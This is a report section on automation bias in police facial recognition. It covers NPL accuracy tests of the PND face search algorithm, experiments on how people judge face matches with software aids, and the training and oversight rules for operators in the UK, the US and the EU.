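A direct test would need four groups: one with training, one with a new display or procedure, one with both and one with neither. It would be worth running because each remedy may make up for a weakness in the other. Recording a judgement before seeing the advice helps only if that judgement is reasonably good. In *To Trust or to Think*, people without AI picked the right ingredient in only 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so training in the task could give users better answers to compare with the advice. A prompt in every case could keep people checking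 the advice after their memory of a course had faded.

The combination could also fail if it made the work too slow. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure, although other studies they cite had conflicting results. If managers added a checking step without allowing more time for each case, staff might rush the check and rely more on the software.

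## Experiments with face searches, fingerprint searches and police decisions

The harm a hurried or trusting operator can do depends partly on how often the software returns a wrong face. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested the program used for PND face searches, made by the company Cognitec.

### What the software returns

The tests in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) as probe images and searched about 180,000 custody photographs for the same people. The collection held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in the other 3,914.

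With no threshold set, the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three of the searches where the collection held it. The software needs a threshold to return nothing when the person is absent. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the share of searches that returned the right photograph when the collection held it, and the second is the share that returned at least one wrong face when it did not.

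| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 0.2 | 99.0 / 2.7 | 99.5 / 13.1 | 99.8 / 32.6 |
| Asian women | 96.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 3.0 | 100 / 20.9 | 100 / 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 99.6 / 5.3 | 100 / 15.8 | 100 / 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 1.2 | 99.4 / 9.9 | 99.5 / 38.5 | 99.7 / 71.6 |
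| Black men | 83.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 0.4 | 99.5 / 6.2 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| White women | 92.1 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 0.1 | 98.9 / 3.2 | 99.5 / 14.9 |
| White men | 90.5 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 1.6 | 99.8 / 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no wrong faces, but it failed to return the right photograph in about one in six searches for Black men. At 0.80 it rarely missed the right photograph, but when a Black woman was not in the collection, about one search in ten returned a stranger's photograph, while the same kind of search for white men returned none. The rate of wrong returns at 0.80 also varied with age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41. The figures for each group are rough. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

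A false match can harm the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, rather than the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and gender of these strangers, assuming that probe images had the same ethnic and gender mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces but only about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of those faces, against 69% of arrests. The real shares would differ because the test collection held equal numbers from each of the six groups, unlike the PND.

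### How likely the top face is to be right

These rates do not tell an operator how far to believe a match, because that also depends on how many of the people police search for are in the collection. Call that share *p*. If *T* is the rate of right returns and *F* the rate of wrong ones, the chance that the top face on a list is the right person is

*p* × *T* / [*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*].

The formula assumes that the right photograph ranks first whenever it is in the collection, as it nearly always did in the tests. It also assumes that police searches work as well as those in the laboratory. *p* cannot be estimated from the tests, so the table shows results for three possible values.

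| Threshold | Half of offenders in the collection | One in five | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 66% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 43% | 14% |

At a threshold of 0.80, only 2.7% of searches for people who aren't in the collection return a wrong face. But if only one offender in twenty has a custody photograph, a third of the top faces returned will be wrong. A match is therefore more likely to be correct in an inquiry into professional burglary than in one where the offender may never have been in custody. Accuracy also varies by group. At 0.80, with one offender in five in the collection, the top face is right about 72% of the time when the probe image shows a Black woman and almost always when it shows a white man. An operator who knew only the average of 90% would trust matches too much for Black women and too little for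 white men.

Police searches are harder than the laboratory searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike much CCTV, and the PND holds about a hundred times as many images as the test collection. If every extra photograph added the same independent chance of a lookalike, the share of searches for people not in the collection that returned a wrong face at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to about 19%. With one offender in five in the collection, the chance that the top face was right would fall from 99% to 56%. This probably overstates the problem, because wrong matches cluster around certain people instead of spreading evenly, but the 99% still can't be assumed to hold in daily police work.

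### Picking a face from a list

The result of a face search depends on the person who reads the software's list. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people's performance on this task with real Australian passport photographs and an earlier version of Cognitec's software. For each applicant, participants saw eight similar faces that the software had picked from a database of more than a million. They had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched. Half the lists contained a photograph of the applicant taken several years earlier.

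The 48 students and members of the public judged 47.6% of the lists correctly. The 24 passport officers, whose job included checking such lists, did about as well, at 48.1%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in cases of suspected fraud, reached 69.1%. The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as the other groups did, but they picked the wrong person much less often. Picking the wrong person is the error that matters most in a police search.

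The passport staff's scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to years in the job. White, Kemp and colleagues had already found no link between accuracy and experience or training in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014). In that study, passport officers compared people in front of them with photo-ID and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

In the 2015 experiments, the eight faces appeared in random order, so the errors mainly reflect the difficulty of the task rather than deference to a ranking. But the software contributes to that difficulty. People made fewer errors in an older test, about 30%, when they looked for a face among ten similar ones. That test used photographs taken on the same day, which made the right face easier to recognize when it was there. Ageing between photographs cannot explain why people in the 2015 experiments also made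 more errors when the right face was absent. White and colleagues suspect that a search of millions of photographs finds better lookalikes.

The experiment may also overstate how accurately people perform in practice, since half the lists contained the right face and participants could not fall into the habit of giving one answer. White and colleagues cite a laboratory study of photo-ID checks in which people became worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. A police operator who works with a strict threshold could have the same problem, because most top-ranked faces are right and the rare wrong one is easy to overlook.

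### When the software gives a verdict

Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* reports five experiments that measured how much people recruited online deferred to a computer's verdicts. Participants first judged whether each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They then judged another 84 pairs, and most groups also saw the computer's verdict of "same" or "different" as a line of text. A real face recognition program had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers changed some of its verdicts to create errors. Between 38 and 53 people used each version of the aid.

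| Aid | Accuracy of the aid | People alone | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Participants knew its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Participants did not know its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
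| Participants knew its accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Participants did not know its accuracy | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate aid improved people's performance, but people using an aid still did worse than the aid alone. With the aid in the top row, participants made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. The aid was wrong about only two pairs, so at least 12 of the 14 mistakes came from overruling the aid when it was right. Under-reliance therefore caused far more of these participants' mistakes than automation bias did.

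Wrong verdicts still reduced accuracy. When the aid in the top row labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than it had been without the aid. Among people who had no aid in either half, it fell by only 3 points. This comparison rests on just two pairs of faces. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock used more pairs and made one aid err only on easy ones, which about 90% of people or more had judged correctly unaided. They expected participants to overrule these verdicts and so be more accurate than the aid, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell, though by less than on hard ones.

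People's accuracy almost didn't change when they used the aid that was right barely more than half the time, even when they knew only that it would be right about "most" pairs. They apparently noticed it was unreliable and gave it little weight.

People lower the machine's score, but that is not a good reason for police to remove the operator. An operator who accepted every verdict would match the aid's accuracy but catch none of its errors, and operators are employed to catch errors. The score also counts a missed match and a false match equally. Carragher and Hancock suggest having people record their judgement without seeing the machine's verdict, then combining the two statistically, a method that has outperformed both people and software in other research. This resembles procedures in which users commit to an answer before they see the advice, except that users don't have to decide how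 much weight to give the advice. The operator would still need a way to flag an absurd match.

### Scores, criminal records and list order

A candidate list can also show how confident the software is and what the police know about each person. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how both kinds of information influenced 149 members of the US public. Participants compared a real surveillance camera image of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent. They rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, then chose one as the robber or said that none matched.

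For one robbery, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated whichever candidate had the highest score as looking most like the robber, at 4.21 out of 7 on average, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores did not affect whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

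For the other robbery, each candidate came with a random biographical detail, and this did affect the choice.

| Detail beside the face | Share of the 84 people who picked someone |
|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 51.2% |
| In prison when the robbery took place | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 22.6% |

About a quarter of those who picked someone chose a man whose record showed he was in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that people noticed the word "prison" but missed the date. Inattention was common, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors when later asked whether six statements about the candidates were true or false.

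Stewart and Kukucka conclude that automation bias impeded the searches, but this goes further than their results, because the scores changed people's impressions and not their decisions. However, the experiment could not have detected every effect of the scores. All three scores were high, and nobody saw the same faces without them, so the scores may have encouraged people to pick somebody. In the task with scores, 74% of participants picked somebody, compared with 57% in the task with biographical details, but the two tasks used different faces. This also weakens the comparison between scores and biographies. The men with scores were all white and those with biographies were all Black, while most of the participants were white, and people find it harder to identify faces of another race.

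Professionals can be influenced in similar ways. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues with fingerprint examiners, who use a database that returns a ranked list of similar prints. The researchers shuffled the search results before the examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. In an earlier study by Dror and Charlton, examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, after hearing either that the suspect had confessed or that he had an alibi. They changed 17% of their judgements.

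In ordinary work, the top rank is informative, so it is sensible to look closely at the print or face ranked first. But if the ranking also influences the examiner's conclusion, that conclusion partly repeats the software's result. An investigator who relies on both then counts some of the same evidence twice.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that operators judge the faces without seeing scores or criminal records, and that the software shuffle the list. Operators could see the hidden information after recording a decision and change their minds, as long as they documented the change. A colleague would then check the first operator's answer without knowing what it was. Another proposal is to add lookalikes who cannot be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. Picking one would be a known error, so police could estimate how often operators make mistakes and tell them when they do.

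In the laboratory's tests, the right photograph came first in nearly every search where the collection held it, and shuffling the list discards that information. The loss is small with three candidates, but an operator with two hundred might tire before reaching the right face, and other research that Stewart and Kukucka cite found that people become less accurate as lists get longer. Hiding criminal records has less of a downside, because a robbery conviction has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same man, and the investigator can consider it later.

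### Training and selecting operators

The specialist examiners' results suggest that people can become good at this work, but White and colleagues could not tell whether the seven examiners owed their accuracy to more natural talent, better training or working beside skilled colleagues. They noted that professional guidelines for training in face comparison had not been properly tested, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy.

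Stewart and Kukucka, citing research by Towler and colleagues, write that training courses have small and inconsistent benefits. Teaching people about particular features has worked somewhat better. In 2021, Towler and colleagues taught novices to compare ears and marks such as scars and freckles, which expert examiners find most useful, and the novices' accuracy improved modestly. That advice would help less with CCTV images too blurred to show such details. Other studies cited by White and colleagues found that people improve when they learn whether each of their answers was right, and police could add this feedback to practice searches at little cost.

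Another option is to choose operators who are already good at the task. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) estimated how much an employer would gain from this. They gave 114 students three face tests, including a simulated passport search with four candidates for each applicant. A week later, the students did another passport search with new faces. The whole group got 70.5% of the second search right, while those who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on the first set of tests got 77.9%.

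The gain of about seven points is modest, but most of it came from fewer false alarms. The selected students wrongly reported a match on 13.1% of lists, compared with 20.8% for the whole group, while their rate of correct matches was only slightly higher, at 78.1% compared with 74.5%. Police might value this more than the overall figure suggests, because a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. The simulated search also predicted later performance better than standard tests of face memory and face matching did, so a police force selecting operators would do best to test them on candidate lists.

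Combining several people's answers helped even more. Balsdon and colleagues averaged the ratings of three randomly chosen students and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.873 for one person to 0.941 for three, and to 0.963 for three students selected for their ability. Adding more than about eight people made little further difference.

The students in these groups never conferred, so one person's mistake could not influence the others. Police get less of this benefit because the investigator who reviews a match usually knows what the operator decided.

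### Why good matchers can still be misled

Skill at matching faces is different from resistance to wrong suggestions. Suppose one operator rejects 80% of lookalikes when working without any score or ranking, but only 60% when the software puts them first with a high score. Another rejects 70% either way. The first operator would do better on an ordinary face test, but the second is safer with the software.

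Carragher and Hancock provide evidence of this gap. When the aid gave a wrong verdict, their participants lost accuracy even on pairs that almost everybody could match unaided, so some of them must have followed the verdict despite having the skill to see that it was wrong. Among the 53 people who used the most accurate aid, those who were better at matching faces did not gain more from it. This is weaker evidence, because skilled people had less room to improve and the measure combines accepting right verdicts with rejecting wrong ones.

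Expertise does not seem to remove the effect of irrelevant information either. The examiners who favoured the top fingerprint were professionals. In a study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, misleading background information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students when they examined a mock scene.

Skill at matching faces should still help indirectly, because wrong verdicts had the largest effect on pairs that people found hard, and better matchers find fewer pairs hard. A face comparison course that improved matching could therefore reduce commission errors without mentioning automation bias. It might not prepare operators for cases where the software's result contradicts their own judgment. Failure-exposure training might do that, provided that it also included correct matches that the software scored low, so that operators did not learn to distrust every suggestion.

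### Whether officers defer to the machine

When an investigator receives a match, the decision is no longer mainly visual, and they can draw on knowledge of the case. The police officers studied by Selten and colleagues could also draw on such knowledge. They showed no automation bias and were more willing to accept advice that agreed with their own judgement.

Officers are not necessarily wrong to favour advice that matches their own judgement. Agreement between two sources is a reason for confidence, and an officer who is right should reject advice that is wrong. It becomes confirmation bias when officers accept or dismiss advice according to whether it suits them, regardless of how strong it is. An experimenter has to know which answers are correct to tell good judgement from stubbornness.

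Officials may follow an algorithm mainly when its output matches a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's research showed no general automation bias but were more likely to rely on a negative algorithmic assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The finding may not hold for officials in general. The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over discriminatory software in the benefits system. They thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

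In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's hiring experiment, people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were less likely to notice that the scores were racially biased. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so something else could explain the link. If police officers behave in the same way, a group they already suspect could be harmed both by software that wrongly returns more of its members and by officers who are less likely to notice that bias. The laboratory's results suggest that these two harms would coincide more for some groups than for others. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Asian men returned wrong faces much more often than searches for white men, but the rate for Black men was close to that for white men.

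People training for command may be less easily swayed by advice than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, the cadets usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

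In trials with AI advice on the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, knowledge of AI and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues think that the academy's teaching on AI and decision-making probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In practice trials, the cadets identified 77% correctly. The public identified 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The adjustment accounted for practice scores, but five trials measure skill only roughly. The public had also answered three years earlier,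 when fewer people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean the cadets were no better at accepting help. But this figure probably does not measure rejection, because it seems to cover all the easier trials with AI advice and to count anyone who kept the same answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. The experiment therefore does not show whether the cadets' resistance also led them to ignore good advice.

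Cadets and a comparison group from the public both changed their answers about as often whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively as when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Officers may need to learn how to judge any adviser's reliability, including a colleague's, more than they need warnings about machines.

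These experiments offer only limited reassurance about face searches. Police officers and cadets could resist advice because they had their own judgement to weigh against it, but an operator comparing strangers has none. Investigators often do, and the greatest danger for them is probably a wrong match to someone they already suspect, because the match and the suspicion both seem to be reasons to stop looking. Training for investigators should include such cases, with an alibi on file that trainees can find if they check.

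## What police officers and database operators are taught

Training in facial recognition varies by job. In the UK, operators of the Police National Database (PND) take a course with an exam, investigators rely mostly on general guidance, and each force designs its own training for staff who use live facial recognition. Few of these programmes mention automation bias. Most only require a person to review the software's result, but in experiments people have accepted wrong results even after reviewing them.

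### Operators of the Police National Database

The Home Office says every PND user receives training from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The table lists the courses in the College's *PND search user* series and the separate course for trainers.

| Course | Who takes it | Length | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | People who need the PND for basic research and intelligence gathering | 3 days | 80% |
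| Advanced | Users who have completed the basic course and need more search functions | 1.5 days | 80% |
| Combined | New users who need both levels | 4 days | 80% |
| Train the trainer | Qualified trainers who will teach the courses in their own organization | 4 days | 80% in each assessment |

New users learn to plan a search, run it, interpret the results and share them appropriately. They must already know the main laws on data protection, human rights and computer misuse. The three-day basic course has to cover PND searches for people, objects, locations and events as well as face search. The College's outlines do not mention face search, automation bias or a date for retraining.

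They do not list a test of face matching either. If the exam has none, an operator could pass by knowing the law and the search functions, and the 80% would be a poor measure of whether that person can tell two similar faces apart. White and colleagues found that this skill varies widely even among passport officers.

Most forces can teach the courses themselves, using staff who have passed the College of Policing's *PND train the trainer* course. These trainers receive national materials and time to adapt them to their own force. This makes it easier to include local procedures, but the teaching can vary as a result. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) describes Scotland's required course as two days long, one day shorter than the College's basic course.

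The Scottish review, which drew on interviews with 17 managers, trainers and operators, confirms that PND training covers face search. But the guidance for users did not cover the technology's limitations or the risk of automation bias, and the training did not address bias in the algorithms. Police Scotland also had no way to find out whether the training made people better at face searches. Refresher sessions were occasional, and more than 80 people were waiting for a place on the course because the force had only 340 licences.

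Scottish operators do receive one instruction aimed at automation bias, which the review calls machine bias. They must disregard the similarity scores beside the faces and rely on their own judgement. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment gives some support for this, but hiding the scores, as they propose, would be more reliable than asking people to ignore them. The instruction also doesn't address the order of the list, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found no procedure to make sure that operators followed it consistently.

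Operators may not get enough practice to make up for what the course leaves out. Police Scotland had about 320 active users in October 2024. In 2023–24 the force ran 3,813 PND face searches, which produced 57 possible matches. If the searches were shared equally, each user would have run about one a month and found a possible match once every five or six years. Staff in the force's central PND bureau, whom the review describes as highly skilled, probably do far more than this, which would leave users elsewhere doing even less.

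Such a low match rate could also change the kind of error operators make. An operator who rejects nearly every list may be more likely to overlook the right face than to accept a wrong one, just as people can overlook rare mismatches. Training would need to include lists that contain the right person as well as lists of lookalikes.

Feedback might help, but operators seldom receive it. The College of Policing's two-day *PND standard auditor* course teaches staff to check how colleagues use the database. In Scotland, however, auditors checked general PND searches but not face searches, and the force kept no figures on how many matches were correct.

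### The reminder after the algorithm tests

After the National Physical Laboratory found demographic bias in the PND's algorithm, police reissued and promoted their existing training and guidance. The Home Office says this was to remind trained users of long-standing manual checks, so that the bias would not influence investigations. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2025), says the National Police Chiefs' Council led the review of this material. In *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), another minister stressed that the checks were in place before the laboratory's tests.

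Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Home Office and the chiefs' council told the data protection regulator that their response included "additional staff training". This could mean new training or a repeat of the existing material. In their answers, the ministers mention only a review of training and guidance.

A reminder to look at every potential match resembles the instruction "you must check" in Skitka's flight simulation, which did not reliably reduce errors. However, Skitka's students could skip the gauges, whereas operators have to look at the faces to choose one. Operators are more likely to look and still pick a lookalike, and a reminder to look cannot help much with that.

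Operators could make better use of information about which searches are most prone to error, such as the laboratory's finding that searches for Black women returned the wrong person far more often than searches for white men. An operator who knew this could ask for a second opinion on the searches most likely to go wrong. This would be the specific kind of trust that Lee and See recommend. In their accounts of the reminder, the ministers do not say whether it covered these differences.

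### Investigators

The PND courses are for people who use the database themselves, so they do not reach investigators who send images to an operator. Biometric Update reports that the police inspectorate found guidance and training mostly for PND operators. The inspectorate wants the College of Policing to include guidance on face searches in the national training programmes for investigators by 30 June 2027. It also recommends mandatory training when the new national facial recognition system arrives, which should be by December 2027.

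Most investigators must corroborate a match, but they have little practice in doing so. The rule may not be enough, since some of Stewart and Kukucka's participants overlooked information printed beside the face showing that the person was in prison at the time of the crime. A course could give investigators case files that contain such an alibi, then show them what they missed.

### General guidance on AI

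Investigators also come under general rules on AI in policing. The broadest is the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*, which all the council's members endorsed in September 2023. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a letter from a government whip to another member of the House of Lords, describes two of the covenant's requirements. Officers must not accept AI outputs uncritically, and forces must have processes to ensure that officers use independent professional judgement instead of relying on automated tools. These requirements effectively prohibit automation bias. They sensibly give forces part of the responsibility, because an officer with no time to check outputs cannot comply. The covenant is a statement of principle rather than a training course, so its effect depends on how each force applies it.

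The council also publishes an AI Playbook, which covers matters such as who is responsible for what when a force introduces a tool. In June 2025 the College of Policing added national guidance, announced in *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025). The part on building AI tools is for project managers, so an officer who uses the finished tool may never read it. For these managers, the College's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) lists what users need to know: force policy, the tool's risks and limitations "to avoid over-reliance", and the principle that humans make the decisions. Users should also learn what data an output comes from, so that they can explain their decisions. Under the College's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025), the person who makes the decision is likewise expected to be aware of the tool's risks.

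The College of Policing calls basic AI literacy "advisable" for all officers and staff, and offers optional online lessons on the fundamentals of AI. Another online course, on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, teaches them the slogan "Use. Check. Own." The College explains that users remain accountable for whatever Copilot writes for them. The course therefore combines an instruction to check with a reminder of responsibility. *Check the box!* tested each separately on mock recruiters, with little success.

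Police.AI, a new national centre within the College, will provide more training. Katz writes that it will teach officers and leaders about the limitations of AI systems, how bias arises and how to evaluate outputs critically. The last topic is the most promising, provided that the lessons deal with particular tools. An officer can check a summary of a witness statement by reading the statement, but needs evidence from outside the software to check a face match. General advice to be critical would not teach either method. Police.AI should also measure how officers behave before and after the training, because Horowitz and Kahn's results raise the possibility that a little knowledge of AI increases over-reliance.

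All police staff must also be trained in data protection law, including the rules on automated decisions, and each force must employ a data protection officer who makes sure this happens. Police officers who know these rules will understand that a person has to be involved in a decision, but the law offers less guidance on how that person can avoid simply agreeing with the computer.

### Staff who use live facial recognition

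Live facial recognition has its own national guidance. In its 2024 version, the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* tells chief officers to produce training materials so that staff fully understand five subjects:

- how to respond to an alert
- the technical capabilities of the system
- its possible effects on people whose biometric data it processes
- the main principles of human rights, data protection and equality law
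- how far it intrudes on those people

Three of the five concern the law or the public, and only the first deals with the point where automation bias would occur. The guidance does not use the term. Its closest passage, on equality, warns that no system is completely free of bias and that some bias also comes from the operator. The guidance does not specify how long training should last, require an exam or set a date for renewal, so a force could comply with either an hour's briefing or a week's course.

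Responding to an alert is in some ways easier than judging the result of a retrospective search. The person is nearby, and an officer can speak to them and ask for identification, so a check that does not depend on the software may take only a few minutes. Under Lyell and Coiera's theory of verification complexity, this should make automation bias less likely. But the check takes place during a police stop, so someone wrongly stopped has already suffered some harm, and officers may read nervousness as a sign that the alert was right. Practice with false alerts would prepare officers for this better than a lecture on the system's capabilities.

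Staff also spend long periods waiting for alerts, which raises the risk of complacency. A wanted person may walk past without setting off the system, and an officer who relies on the cameras could miss a face they would otherwise have recognized. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that practice with faces the system misses would help, but none of the College's five subjects specifically covers such misses.

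This College of Policing guidance does not cover retrospective searches or searches that an officer starts from a phone. The government now wants firmer rules for all of these uses. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a proposed law and an independent regulator, which would consult on a new code of practice. The code could set minimum standards for training, though the plan does not yet specify any.

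### Staff who search passport and immigration photographs

The Home Office (2026) sets more demanding conditions for its own staff. Its rules of 28 August 2026 cover searches of passport and immigration photographs for teams inside the department, such as Border Force. Staff who handle these requests must have had training specific to face searches. Some officers can also search the immigration photographs directly, but must first take training on the system and demonstrate that they are "sufficiently skilled in facial matching".

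This requirement to prove skill has better experimental support than anything in the PND course outlines. Balsdon and colleagues found that people selected by their scores on face tests reported fewer false matches. The benefit at the Home Office will depend on how hard the test is and whether it resembles the real task. The published rules give no pass mark, and the department has withheld some passages as sensitive.

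The immigration system rates each possible match as high, medium or low. The rules describe this rating as an indicator and "not definitive", and tell officers to satisfy themselves that the match is right, then confirm their decision with another officer. A second opinion is most useful when the second officer does not know the first officer's decision, but the rules do not require this. An officer who hears "I think this is him, do you agree?" may agree without making an independent judgement.

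The rules also cover omission errors, which police guidance tends to neglect. If a search finds no match, officers must not conclude that the person's photograph is absent from the databases, because the software may have failed to match it. This can be taught in one sentence, and PND operators could benefit from it too, particularly in Scotland, where the quality of many custody photographs is too poor for searching.

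A weakness of the rules is that they require proof of skill only from people with direct access to the system, yet leave some of the final decisions to officers who may never have taken a test. When an officer without direct access asks for a search, the trained staff send back the images that the software identified as possible matches. The requesting officer must then decide whether any of them shows the right person, and at least one other officer must also compare the faces. The rules require these officers to have training only in their immigration and customs powers, not in face matching.

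### Federal agencies in the United States

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven had begun using commercial or nonprofit face search services without requiring any training in facial recognition. They ran about 60,000 searches with no training requirement in place, and by April 2023 only two had introduced one.

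FBI officials had told colleagues inside the bureau that certain staff must take training before using one of the services, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. Of 196 staff who had used the service, 10 (about 5%) had completed the training.

At that level, even an excellent course would barely change the bureau's results. Suppose it cut the number of wrong matches trainees accept by a third, roughly what teaching about automation bias achieved with Skitka's students. If all 196 people ran the same number of searches, the bureau would accept about 1.7% fewer wrong matches. Making the course a condition of access, as the Home Office does for its immigration system, would do more than improving its content.

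### Detroit's settlement and the fall in searches

In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. The settlement legally requires the city to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of misidentification for people of colour. It also bars police from arresting anyone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

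The condition about line-ups addresses a common verification mistake. The software picks a face because it looks like the person in the probe image, so a witness who saw the offender may well pick the same face from a line-up. The police then seem to have two pieces of evidence, but the second largely results from the first. An officer who understands this will look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

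Searches then became rare. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives these figures:

| Year | Face searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The number of searches had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, before the settlement. The steepest fall came in 2024, but the settlement took effect only halfway through that year, and by then the city was also facing a lawsuit from Porcha Woodruff, another person wrongly arrested after a search. The settlement also changed the rules as well as requiring training. A detective who can no longer arrest someone on a match and a line-up has less reason to ask for a search, regardless of training. Some of the city's police commissioners also wanted fewer searches, and one told reporters that the technology should be a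 last resort.

To separate the effect of training from all this, the department would have had to train some units before others while applying the same rules to everyone. It would also have needed a different measure, because the number of searches shows how often officers want to use the software, but not how well they judge its results. Officers could run only nine searches a year and still believe every match.

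Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anything from below 1% to nearly half, so the outcomes do not settle the matter either. The fall in searches might even include some under-reliance, if detectives are now avoiding searches that would have helped find a violent offender. Biometric Update reports that the 2025 searches included three for murders and three for aggravated assaults, so police were at least still using the software for serious crimes.

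### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and generally classes face searches by police as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of this bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

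For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent and trained people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separate checks make this stricter than the Home Office's rule, under which a second officer may simply confirm the first one's decision. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border forces from the requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

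These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as face searches, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not set a length for any training or require a test of whether it works. An organization could try to meet the duty on awareness with a short talk about automation bias. Such a talk helped Skitka's students but not professional pilots, who have more in common with experienced police staff than the students do.

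### Proposals for better police training

Several bodies have proposed improvements, but none appears to have tested them on police staff. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner suggests regular refresher training, perhaps online, and a technical lead to deal with concerns about bias in the algorithms. PND users in Scotland want a group where they could compare methods. These changes would help staff keep up with new procedures, and a user group might also make careful checking more visible to colleagues, but they would not by themselves show operators their own mistakes.

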